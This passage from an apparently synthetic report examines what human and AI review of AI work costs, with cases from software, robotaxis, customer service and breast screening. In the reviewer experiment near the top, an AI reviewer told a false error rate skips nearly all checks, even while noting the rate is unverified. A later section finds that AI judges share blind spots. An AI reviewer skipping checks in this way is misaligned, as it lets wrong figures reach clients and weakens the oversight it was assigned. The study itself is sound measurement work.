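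Lijo ran a controlled experiment on how such a reviewer decides how much to check. The task was the one-page brief from his example, with revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. He took the figures from company filings published after the models' training data were collected, so the right answers were known and the models could not have memorised them. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the drafts, and Lijo planted a single wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the drafts by looking up lines in the filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

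The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or higher it checked every line. These choices are close to what follows from the arithmetic in its instructions, though the reviewer ignored the benefit of a partial check.

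He then told it that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong number, compared with none when it had the true rate. By the figures in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up the line that exposed an error, it corrected the error.

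Reviewing could also be a waste. On drafts without planted errors, having Haiku write the brief and Sonnet review it cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write it alone, and neither method produced a mistake. Haiku made no mistakes in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, under the 4.5% at which a full check pays for itself. The firm in this experiment could have dropped the review, but it would have known that only by doing the reviews first.

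The study is small and tests one reviewer, which was told its costs explicitly. Lijo fixed the design in advance but did not register it externally. The study's main limitation as evidence about AI reviewers is that he chose the errors himself, so it shows whether a reviewer checks but not whether it would recognise the kind of mistake AI makes on its own.

### Do AI checkers share the blind spots of the AI they check?

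Several studies have compared the mistakes of different models and found that models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

Using a different company's model may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found, on several sets of preference data, that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. Paying for a stronger model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge that grade work against a list of criteria made coinciding errors, even in the vendors' more expensive versions.

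Adding judges has a limited effect for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models 1,000 items to judge and calculated that together they provided as much information as 2.18 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

The average correlation between two judges' errors in that study was 0.39. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one error in five. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same error 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, both would miss it about 10% of the time, so adding the second reviewer would only halve the number of missed errors.

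Part of this agreement may reflect the human answers that the judges are scored against. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests AI judges in several languages, the five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People also disagree about how natural a sentence sounds, and a judge that departs from the human label on a matter of taste has not necessarily made a mistake. The study of rubric judges could not separate shared error from unclear criteria. Neither problem arises with a wrong revenue figure, but both arise with much of what a professional reviewer looks for.

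Some blind spots come from information the reviewer lacks, and a firm can remove those. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that an AI judge did harm as a checker when it couldn't see the task, and nearly as much when it saw the user's request but not the constraints on the answer. Sumner withheld the writer's reasoning from his reviewers, but they could still compare the new code with the rules for the port.

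Shared blind spots also affect how long people should spend checking. Suppose an AI reviewer cuts the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 2% in the original example. If the remaining errors are no harder to find, the best human check shortens from 12.3 minutes to 4.3, and 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. But errors that both AI systems miss are likely to be well hidden. If a person needs ten minutes to find one instead of five, the error rate at which further checking stops being worthwhile doubles to 1.7%. The best check then lasts under two minutes, and twice as many errors escape as before the firm added the reviewer. The total cost per draft still falls, from about 18 minutes to 12, so a firm that bears the whole cost would be right to make the change, even though its clients would receive more reports with mistakes.

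## What does agent work cost next to human review?

So far this report has treated the AI's work as free and counted only the reviewer's time. That is close enough for a draft that takes a chatbot a few minutes. But an agent that works for hours can cost tens or even thousands of dollars, so the buyer has to consider the price of its work as well as the reviewer's wage.

### What the seller charges for

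Most developers price their models by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word on average. They charge one rate for tokens the model reads (input) and a higher one for tokens it writes (output). An agent rereads its instructions and its earlier work at every step, so sellers store that text and charge a much lower "cached" rate for reading it again. OpenAI lists these standard prices per million tokens for its GPT-6 models:

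| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | A million tokens of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $2.50 |

The last column applies the list prices to the token mix in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which recorded the tokens agents used on five programming tasks. At the highest effort setting, cached input made up 94.4% of the tokens, fresh input 3.1% and output 2.5%, but output accounted for half of the cost. At the lowest setting, output made up a larger share of the tokens, and the same calculation gives $3.36 per million tokens for Astra.

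Long runs can cost more per token. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, input and cache rates double once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. The long-context rate for output is $75, so a million tokens in the same mix would cost about $4.40. Anthropic has cut the price of cached text on Claude Fable 5.2 to a fortieth of the ordinary input price, compared with a tenth on most of its other models. If Astra had the same discount, a million tokens of agent work would cost $1.80.

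Some sellers also charge for time. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists a Managed Agents fee of $0.08 per hour of running time, on top of the token rates. Eight hours would add 64 cents, so tokens still make up nearly all of the bill.

Under both schemes the buyer pays as much for a failed run as for a good one. With a subscription per employee, or seat, a rejected draft costs the buyer nothing extra until the analyst reaches her usage limit. If a firm pays $100 a month for her seat and she releases 80 reports that month, the software costs $1.25 per report. The seller bears the cost of retries within the limit, which is a reason to set one. Seat and token pricing can overlap, since OpenAI also lists token rates for models used inside ChatGPT.

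Sellers of customer-service software sometimes charge per resolved case. Suppose the price is $1, and the software resolves 60 of 100 cases and passes the rest to staff. The buyer pays $60, and the seller bears the computing cost of the other 40. How well this protects the buyer depends on what the contract counts as resolved. If a case counts as resolved when the customer stops writing, the buyer also pays for wrong answers that customers believe. Auditing a case for five minutes costs $2.50 in wages at $30 an hour, more than twice the price of the case.

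None of the four schemes covers the reviewer's time, though a seller can promise less to review. OpenAI claims that Astra completes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, "which means less rework and lower cost per task". That could offset some of the fivefold price difference between Astra and Sol, but buyers would have to test the claim on their own work.

### What an hour of work costs

Buyers can't predict a task's cost from the price per token, because agents use very different numbers of tokens on the same job. Task horizons don't help much either, because METR gives its agents enough tokens for their success rate to level off. METR (2026) describes this as roughly the same as reporting the score at a high level of spending. An agent with a published horizon of several hours could therefore cost more than the person it replaces.

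In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI agents from a METR chart of how each model's 50% horizon grows with spending. He divided the cost of a task at the horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. Every model has a point where this hourly cost is lowest, which Ord calls its sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra hour of horizon costs more than the last.

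| Model | Where on the chart | Cost per hour of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Best case | $120 |

Attempts at these costs fail half the time, so each success costs about twice as much. Ord concludes that there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising with task length, and that use of agents in practice will increasingly lag behind METR's trend. His sample is small, and he suspects that the chart overstates the cost of OpenAI's models, perhaps several times over, because METR had to estimate their prices. All the models are now at least a year old.

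Even so, the GPT-5 figures show that whether compute or review costs more can change with task length, even for one model. Suppose a reviewer paid $120 an hour spends 27% of the task's length checking the work, as the GDPval graders did. On a 45-minute task, GPT-5 costs about $10 and the check about $24. On a two-hour task, GPT-5 costs $240 and the check $65. Checking time grows in proportion to the task's length, while the token cost grows about 25-fold.

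In July 2026, METR (2026) compared agents with people on total spending, including the cost of the computers that run experiments. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

METR tested several models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors told METR that making the training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then spent more than $10,000 on the models' runs and estimated horizons of between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again, but those from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were real.

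Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR kept four computing nodes on continuously and thinks a more careful set-up would be much cheaper, though it doubts that this would change the horizons much. METR judged that only about 70% of the contributions from the best models were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept. Someone still has to sort out the other 30%, even on a problem where a program measures the score.

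### Falling prices and rising bills

Agents have become much cheaper for a fixed standard of work. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of three to 18.

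Token prices can fall while the cost of the best results rises, because each improvement at the frontier takes so much more computing. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as many tokens, that score costs ten times as much. Costs therefore fall for a firm that is satisfied with last year's quality and rise for one that always gives its hardest task to the newest model.

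The evidence is weakest for agent work. Two of the benchmarks consist of science and mathematics questions. The third, SWE-bench Verified, tests models on fixing bugs in real software, but its estimate rests on 13 data points. The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall in cost to an annual rise of nearly 50%.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to build a quality-adjusted price index like those that statistical agencies use. He matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale that he fitted to benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year. Tracking each model's own price over time shows a fall of only 7%, because sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one for about the same price. The index fell in steps and did not drop at all between January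 and July 2026.

Firms want to know the price of a finished task, but Zhu found no reliable trend in it. On a logarithmic scale, one version of the index rises by 0.31 a year, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48, and every confidence interval includes zero. He has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. The problem is that Artificial Analysis measured how many tokens each model needs per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that the same number applied in every earlier month.

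Emberson and Roodman, at the research group Epoch AI, estimate a far steeper decline, with the cost of reaching a given level of performance falling about 13-fold a year since 2023. They track the cheapest way to reach each level across models and settings. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on their frontier, so his index cannot be used to check their estimate. The two rates, 40% and 13-fold a year, are too far apart to support a forecast, but both are steep enough to matter when the reviewer's wage doesn't change.

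### A bill for one report

The costs below are for an analysis task of GDPval's average length, 404 minutes, which costs $361 by hand. Human review takes 109 minutes and costs $86, or about $47 an hour. The acceptance rate is 85%, close to GPT-5.5's GDPval score. Neither Sol nor Astra has a published GDPval score.

This estimate assumes that an agent takes 100 steps and reads an average of 100,000 tokens at each, for a total of 10 million. At the prices above, that costs $5 with Sol and $25 with Astra. OpenAI claimed in 2025 that the best models were about 100 times cheaper than experts on these tasks, which implies around $3.60 per task, so 10 million tokens is probably a high estimate for this kind of work.

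| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (10 million) | $5 | $25 |
| Review (109 minutes) | $86 | $86 |
| Cost per attempt | $91 | $111 |
| Cost per accepted result, at 85% accepted | $107 | $131 |
| Review's share of the bill | 95% | 77% |

This assumes the reviewer sends a rejected draft back to the agent and reads the next one in full. If she does the rejected tasks by hand instead, the expected cost is $145 with Sol and $165 with Astra. All of these costs are less than half of the $361, but the token price has little effect on the difference. Free tokens would cut the Astra cost by 23%, while halving the review time would cut it by 39%.

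Review also makes the more expensive model easier to justify. Without review, Astra would need five times Sol's success rate to be worth five times the price. When each attempt also costs $86 to review, Astra is the better buy if 85% of its attempts are accepted, unless Sol's acceptance rate reaches 70%. Review costs more than the model, so price per token alone is a poor basis for choosing one.

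Published accounts of AI costs tend to count only tokens. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a research paper that discloses the AI work behind it, is more careful than most, pricing each class of token separately and identifying the work it could not price. But its totals still cover only token charges, so they leave out web search charges and the time people spent reading the output.

### When compute costs more than the reviewer

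The acceptance rate does not affect how the cost splits between compute and review, because each new attempt uses tokens and must be reviewed. Only token use and review time affect the split. The next table gives compute's share of the cost with Astra, for a reviewer who costs $47 an hour.

| Review time | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 24% | 76% | 97% | Over 99% |
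| 30 minutes | 10% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 109 minutes | 3% | 23% | 74% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 1% | 6% | 40% | 87% |

A million Astra tokens cost as much as 3.2 minutes of this reviewer's time, so compute costs more than review when the agent uses more than a million tokens per 3.2 minutes of checking. Sol costs a fifth as much, so a million of its tokens cost the same as 38 seconds of review. For a programmer who costs $150 an hour, the rate METR uses, a million Astra tokens cost as much as one minute of her time. If she spends half an hour on a change, the agent can use 30 million Astra tokens before it costs more than she does.

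Whether compute costs more than review on longer tasks depends on how checking time grows with task length. With Astra, the 10 million tokens in the bill work out at $3.70 per hour of human-equivalent work. If checking always takes 27% of the time a human would need to do the task, review costs about $12.80 per hour of that work and remains the larger cost at any task length. If every check takes half an hour, Astra's tokens cost more than review on tasks longer than about six and a half hours.

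Both calculations assume that an agent's token use grows in proportion to the length of the task. If it grows faster than that on long tasks, as GPT-5's did on METR's chart, compute can come to cost more than human review, even when longer tasks also take longer to review.

### The price of an automated review

AI review is sold by the token, like other agent work, so its price depends on how much the reviewer reads. Using 2 million tokens to review a change to a program costs $1 with Sol or $5 with Astra, and $5 would buy two minutes of the $150-an-hour programmer's time. In software, AI review replaces a colleague's first reading for faults, but not the decision about whether the change is wanted.

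How much an AI review saves depends on what the programmer does afterwards. In the previous section's example, the AI review shortened the ideal human check by eight minutes, which is $20 of the programmer's time and several times the price of the review. If she still reads every line, the firm pays for the AI review and saves none of her time.

An AI reviewer can also reject bad drafts before a person sees them, which saves the most when many drafts are bad. Suppose it costs $5 per report, catches half of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. If 85% of drafts are acceptable, it lowers the cost of an accepted result by less than $2, because the expert still has to read nearly everything. If 39% are acceptable, GPT-5's rate, it saves about $54 per accepted result.

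The large saving comes from removing human review. Each released report would then cost about $32 instead of $131, but 8% would be faulty. If the expert would have caught every fault, the firm saves money as long as each faulty report costs it less than about $1,200, not counting any loss to the client.

### Cheaper tokens and longer jobs

Applying the price trends to the Astra bill for a year gives very different results for routine work and for work at the frontier.

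| Change in compute cost over a year | Compute per attempt | Total with review | Review's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | $111 | 77% |
| 40% lower (Zhu, price per token) | $15 | $101 | 85% |
| 5 times lower (Gundlach and colleagues, fixed score) | $5 | $91 | 95% |
| 13 times lower (Epoch AI, fixed performance) | $2 | $88 | 98% |
| 3 times higher (Gundlach and colleagues, best model) | $75 | $161 | 53% |
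| 18 times higher (Gundlach and colleagues, best model) | $450 | $536 | 16% |

For a task that today's models already do well, even the steepest fall in AI prices cuts the total cost by only about a fifth, and nearly all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage.

Sumner's rewrite of Bun, by contrast, used about $165,000 of tokens, while his own time up to the merge would have cost less than $20,000 at $150 an hour, even if he had worked twelve hours on each of the 11 days. He thought the rewrite would otherwise have taken three engineer-years, which would have cost far more, about $900,000 at the same rate.

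A job of that size without Bun's tests would need far more human reading, which would raise the wage bill. If the cost of the same work fell 13-fold, the tokens for repeating the Bun job would cost under $13,000, and Sumner's 11 days could again cost more than the tokens. But the rising cost of the best models suggests that buyers spend much of the saving on harder work, where computing could still cost more than the reviewer's wage.

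## What has happened where supervision was reduced?

Software companies, robotaxi operators, customer-service departments and breast-screening programmes have cut the human time spent on each result. Their published figures vary in quality, but they show how much time people still spend and how output changed, and give some idea of what went wrong.

### A software company that doubled its pull requests

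In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests and of when each developer used AI.

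The company approached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Developers were active 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, so each pull request took roughly 0.34 active days instead of 0.67. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

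AI probably accounts for only part of the doubling. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Two methods that compare new users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with months of use. The gain was much larger in code written since 2022 (44%) than in older code (12%).

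The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many developers acted as reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

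The next table converts these percentages into numbers of pull requests, starting from 100 in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one colleague reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A colleague wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No colleague reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

About 42% of the extra pull requests had no review by a colleague. If colleagues had done the same 211 reviews and the company had kept its old review rate of 89%, it could have handled about 237 pull requests, an increase of 137 instead of 210. By that measure, 65% of the increase in output was possible at the old level of supervision. The share is 32% if only reviews with a written comment count.

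Both figures are rough. The developer who submits AI-written code may have read it closely, so code that no colleague reviewed may still have been checked. The company could also have asked more people to review.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, a merged change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to modify in two years, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such problems.

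People still decided what to build, instructed the AI and approved most changes. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some pull requests by itself. The software cost little compared with the staff. Developers used an average of $856 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, the price of about eight minutes of a programmer's time at the $150 an hour METR uses.

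The setting was unusually favourable because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### Does more code mean more software?

A pull request is an intermediate step in producing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used activity and AI-use records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, to compare developers who adopted an AI tool with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with agents that work in conversation with a programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

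The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the same developers produced 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total usage. So at least some of the additional software attracted few users or drew users away from existing apps.

The researchers attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, and higher values mean easier replacement. As a rough calculation at 0.25, suppose releases need both coding and other human effort, the other effort stays the same, and 180% more coding yields 30% more releases. Unlimited coding would then raise releases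 by only about 33% from their original level.

The data do not show which kind of human work limits releases. It may be code review, but people also have to decide what is worth building, test it with users and sell it. If those steps hold releases back, dropping code review would add little.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says human code review became its bottleneck as Claude generated more code, and sees this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, so the figure measures how much Anthropic delegates and is weak evidence of how much goes unchecked. The estimate is also self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

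### How much code goes unreviewed elsewhere?

Few companies that merge code without human review publish the results. Bun is an exception, with 19 known faults reported from its rewrite. Public code repositories do show how common merging without review is.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviews at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without traces of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight. The low rates were concentrated among a small group of people who run fleets of agents, and less than 30% of their pull requests received a human review.

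Fleet operators' review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so part of the gap reflects who they are and which projects they work on. The drop from 50% to under 30% better measures what changed as they automated.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little history in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. One would expect the opposite if reviewers spent their time where mistakes were most likely. These findings do not show whether the unreviewed code was worse.

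### Driving: no saving until the driver leaves

A car that drives itself under supervision saves its driver no time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, for example, still requires constant human supervision, so in the ceiling formula from GDPval the checking time V is as long as the trip, and the speed-up cannot exceed 1. A private owner may still find the trip less tiring. A taxi company with a safety driver in each car pays the same wages as before and must also buy the sensors and computers.

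The driver can account for more than half of the total cost of a conventional taxi, according to International Energy Agency figures in Salvador's (2026) *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. A company gets nearly all of the saving at once, when it takes the driver out of the car. Tesla has not reached that point in California, where all of its robotaxis have a safety driver, but it runs driverless ones in Texas, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

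Driverless cars still depend on people in offices. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a U.S. senator, asked seven companies how many remote staff they have and what those people do. The replies came from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and from robotaxi companies including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. Waymo, the largest American operator, gave enough figures to work out how much human time each ride takes:

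| Waymo, February 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Remote assistance agents on duty at any time | About 70 |
| Vehicles | Over 3,000 |
| Paid trips per week | Over 400,000 |
| Miles per week | Over 4 million |
| Vehicles per agent on duty (calculated) | About 43 |
| Agent time per trip (calculated) | About 1.8 minutes |

The ratio of 43 vehicles per agent understates each agent's workload because many of the cars are parked or charging at any moment. Assuming the cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are moving at a typical time, or 17 per agent. At that speed, each paid trip takes about 30 minutes of driving, including the empty miles between passengers. Remote staff would therefore spend around 6% of the time a driver would have spent, and less if they are idle for part of their shift.

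According to Waymo's letter, agents answer questions from the cars and do not watch any particular one. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request. An available agent suggests a path or confirms what the camera shows, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo says the software settles the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. A specialised team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

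Other companies divide the work differently. Tesla's remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, at speeds of up to 10 miles an hour. At Zoox, supervisors track how busy the remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available when there are too few staff to help the vehicles. Staff time then limits the number of rides, much as a reviewer's time limits the number of reports a firm can release.

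According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, none of the seven companies would say how often its staff step in. Waymo also treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, so the ratios here are averages over the whole fleet and do not show how staffing rises in bad weather or in a new city.

Besides remote assistance, robotaxis need cleaning, repairs, customer support and people who drive out to stranded cars. A 2024 study by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, which Salvador summarises, modelled all the frontline jobs and projected that robotaxis would need 57% to 76% less frontline labour than ordinary taxis. Waymo's figures imply a larger saving, 94% of driving time, which is expected because they cover only driving. The study's projection depends on assumed staffing ratios.

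The International Energy Agency found that driverless taxis still cost passengers more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China, though the gap has narrowed. In the 2024 model, labour remained a significant expense, and the most important factors were how many miles each car drives and how much of the day it carries passengers.

### What went wrong on the road

The best independent evidence on failures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (Domonoske, 2026, *Are robotaxis finally here?*, NPR). The institute studied only Waymo because no other company had released the necessary data. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and reckless ones, and some safety experts would prefer to compare robotaxis with professional drivers.

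The mistakes that remain are often unlike a person's. A Waymo that Domonoske ordered in Los Angeles caused trouble for construction workers trying to get a large truck through an intersection. In May 2026 Waymo recalled vehicles after floodwater washed one of its cars off a road in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

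Human advice can also cause errors. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Waymo's software can reject bad suggestions, but it accepted this one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances, though a single incident can't establish an error rate. Judging the effect of remote agents at 400,000 rides a week would require knowing how many such errors they make and how many they prevent, and the companies have published neither number.

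### Customer service: how much does a resolved case save?

A customer-service chatbot usually works unsupervised. The customer acts on its answer, and a person gets involved only if the chatbot hands the case over or the customer asks for a person. The share of cases the chatbot closes alone is its resolution rate, and some sellers charge for those cases.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna compared this with the work of 700 full-time agents, and said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting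 people again so that customers could always reach a person.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 jobs after a voice bot took over some of its calls. In August it dropped the plan, apologised and conceded that the jobs were not redundant. The union said call numbers had been rising.

Both companies used models that are now old, and neither published an error rate. Their experience does show that a company can have a high resolution rate and still have too few staff. One reason can be illustrated with a hypothetical firm whose cases take its staff ten minutes on average and whose software resolves 60% of them.

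| What happens to the other cases | Staff minutes per original case | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| They take ten minutes, like the average case | 4.0 | 60% |
| Staff also need two minutes to read the earlier chat | 4.8 | 52% |
| The software resolves mostly the short cases, so the rest take 15 minutes | 6.0 | 40% |
| Both | 6.8 | 32% |
| Both, and one "resolved" case in ten comes back | 7.8 | 22% |

A manager who cuts staff by 60% because the software resolves 60% of cases will have far too few people left. The last row matters most for a firm that counts a case as resolved when the customer stops writing, because customers the software misled return later with a harder problem.

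Even so, the 22% to 32% saving from unsupervised resolution in this example is roughly double the saving from assistance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a 14% gain in problems resolved per hour with assistance, which works out at about 12% less time per problem. But when resolution is unsupervised, nobody at the firm sees the wrong answers before the customer does.

### Breast screening: from two readers to one

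In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of that work by randomly assigning 105,934 women either to the standard procedure or to one in which AI assessed each examination first. In the AI group, low-risk examinations went to one radiologist and the others to two, and the radiologists could see the AI's marks on the images. About 90% of examinations in this group needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

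If nine examinations in ten need one reading and the tenth needs two, the average falls from 2 readings to 1.1, a drop of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured drop of 44.2%. Radiologists did about 880 fewer readings for every 1,000 women.

Radiologists using AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, without a significant rise in false alarms. More detections are not always better, because screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, which women discover between screenings, is more informative because it includes tumours that readers missed. The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the new procedure led to more interval cancers.

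Interval cancers did not increase when AI was used. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% difference is not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes, so the trial is better evidence that AI did no harm than that it reduced missed cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

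Results outside the trial were similar. When Denmark's programme introduced AI, the reading workload fell by 33.5% and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and called women back at about the same rate either way. Neither was a randomised trial, so other changes could explain part of the improvement.

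A radiologist still read every examination in MASAI. Under that rule, AI can cut the number of readings by at most half, and the trial came close to that limit. Removing the last reader would save the remaining readings, so the trial achieved about 44% of the total possible saving in readings while keeping supervision.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. In a programme that finds five cancers per 1,000 women, this suggests the last radiologist adds about 0.3 per 1,000, or one more cancer for every 3,300 or so readings. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the true difference could be zero. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which a radiologist may be better at ruling out. Many health services would still pay for 3,300 readings to find one more cancer, because a missed tumour is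 a very expensive error.

### The four compared

| | Human time per unit, before and after | Output | Failures | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (He and colleagues) | About 0.67 working days per pull request, then 0.34 | 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer | More reverts per developer, but not as a share of pull requests; hidden defects unknown | Direct the AI and approve most changes, often without comment |
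| Driving (Waymo) | About 30 minutes per trip, then under 2, plus cleaning and repairs | Over 400,000 paid trips a week | 68% fewer crashes per mile; some unusual mistakes | Answer cars' requests and deal with collisions |
| Customer service (Klarna) | Two-thirds of chats needed no agent, by the company's count | Chats took 2 minutes instead of 11 | The company conceded lower quality | Take the cases the software hands over |
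| Breast screening (MASAI) | 2 readings per woman, then about 1.1 | Same number of women, 29% more cancers found | No significant rise in false alarms or missed cancers | Read every examination at least once |

The "before" figure for driving is a calculation of the driver's time, because Waymo never ran the same service with ordinary taxis. The software figure covers all the work on a pull request, including writing it, while the screening figure covers only reading. The software saving therefore comes largely from faster writing, and the savings in the other rows come from removing a person from the process.

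The evidence is strongest for screening, because it had a randomised trial and a good measure of missed errors, and weakest for customer service. Screening also kept more supervision. Sweden removed the second of two checks, while Klarna removed the only person who would have seen the answer before the customer did.

### Why some supervision is cheap

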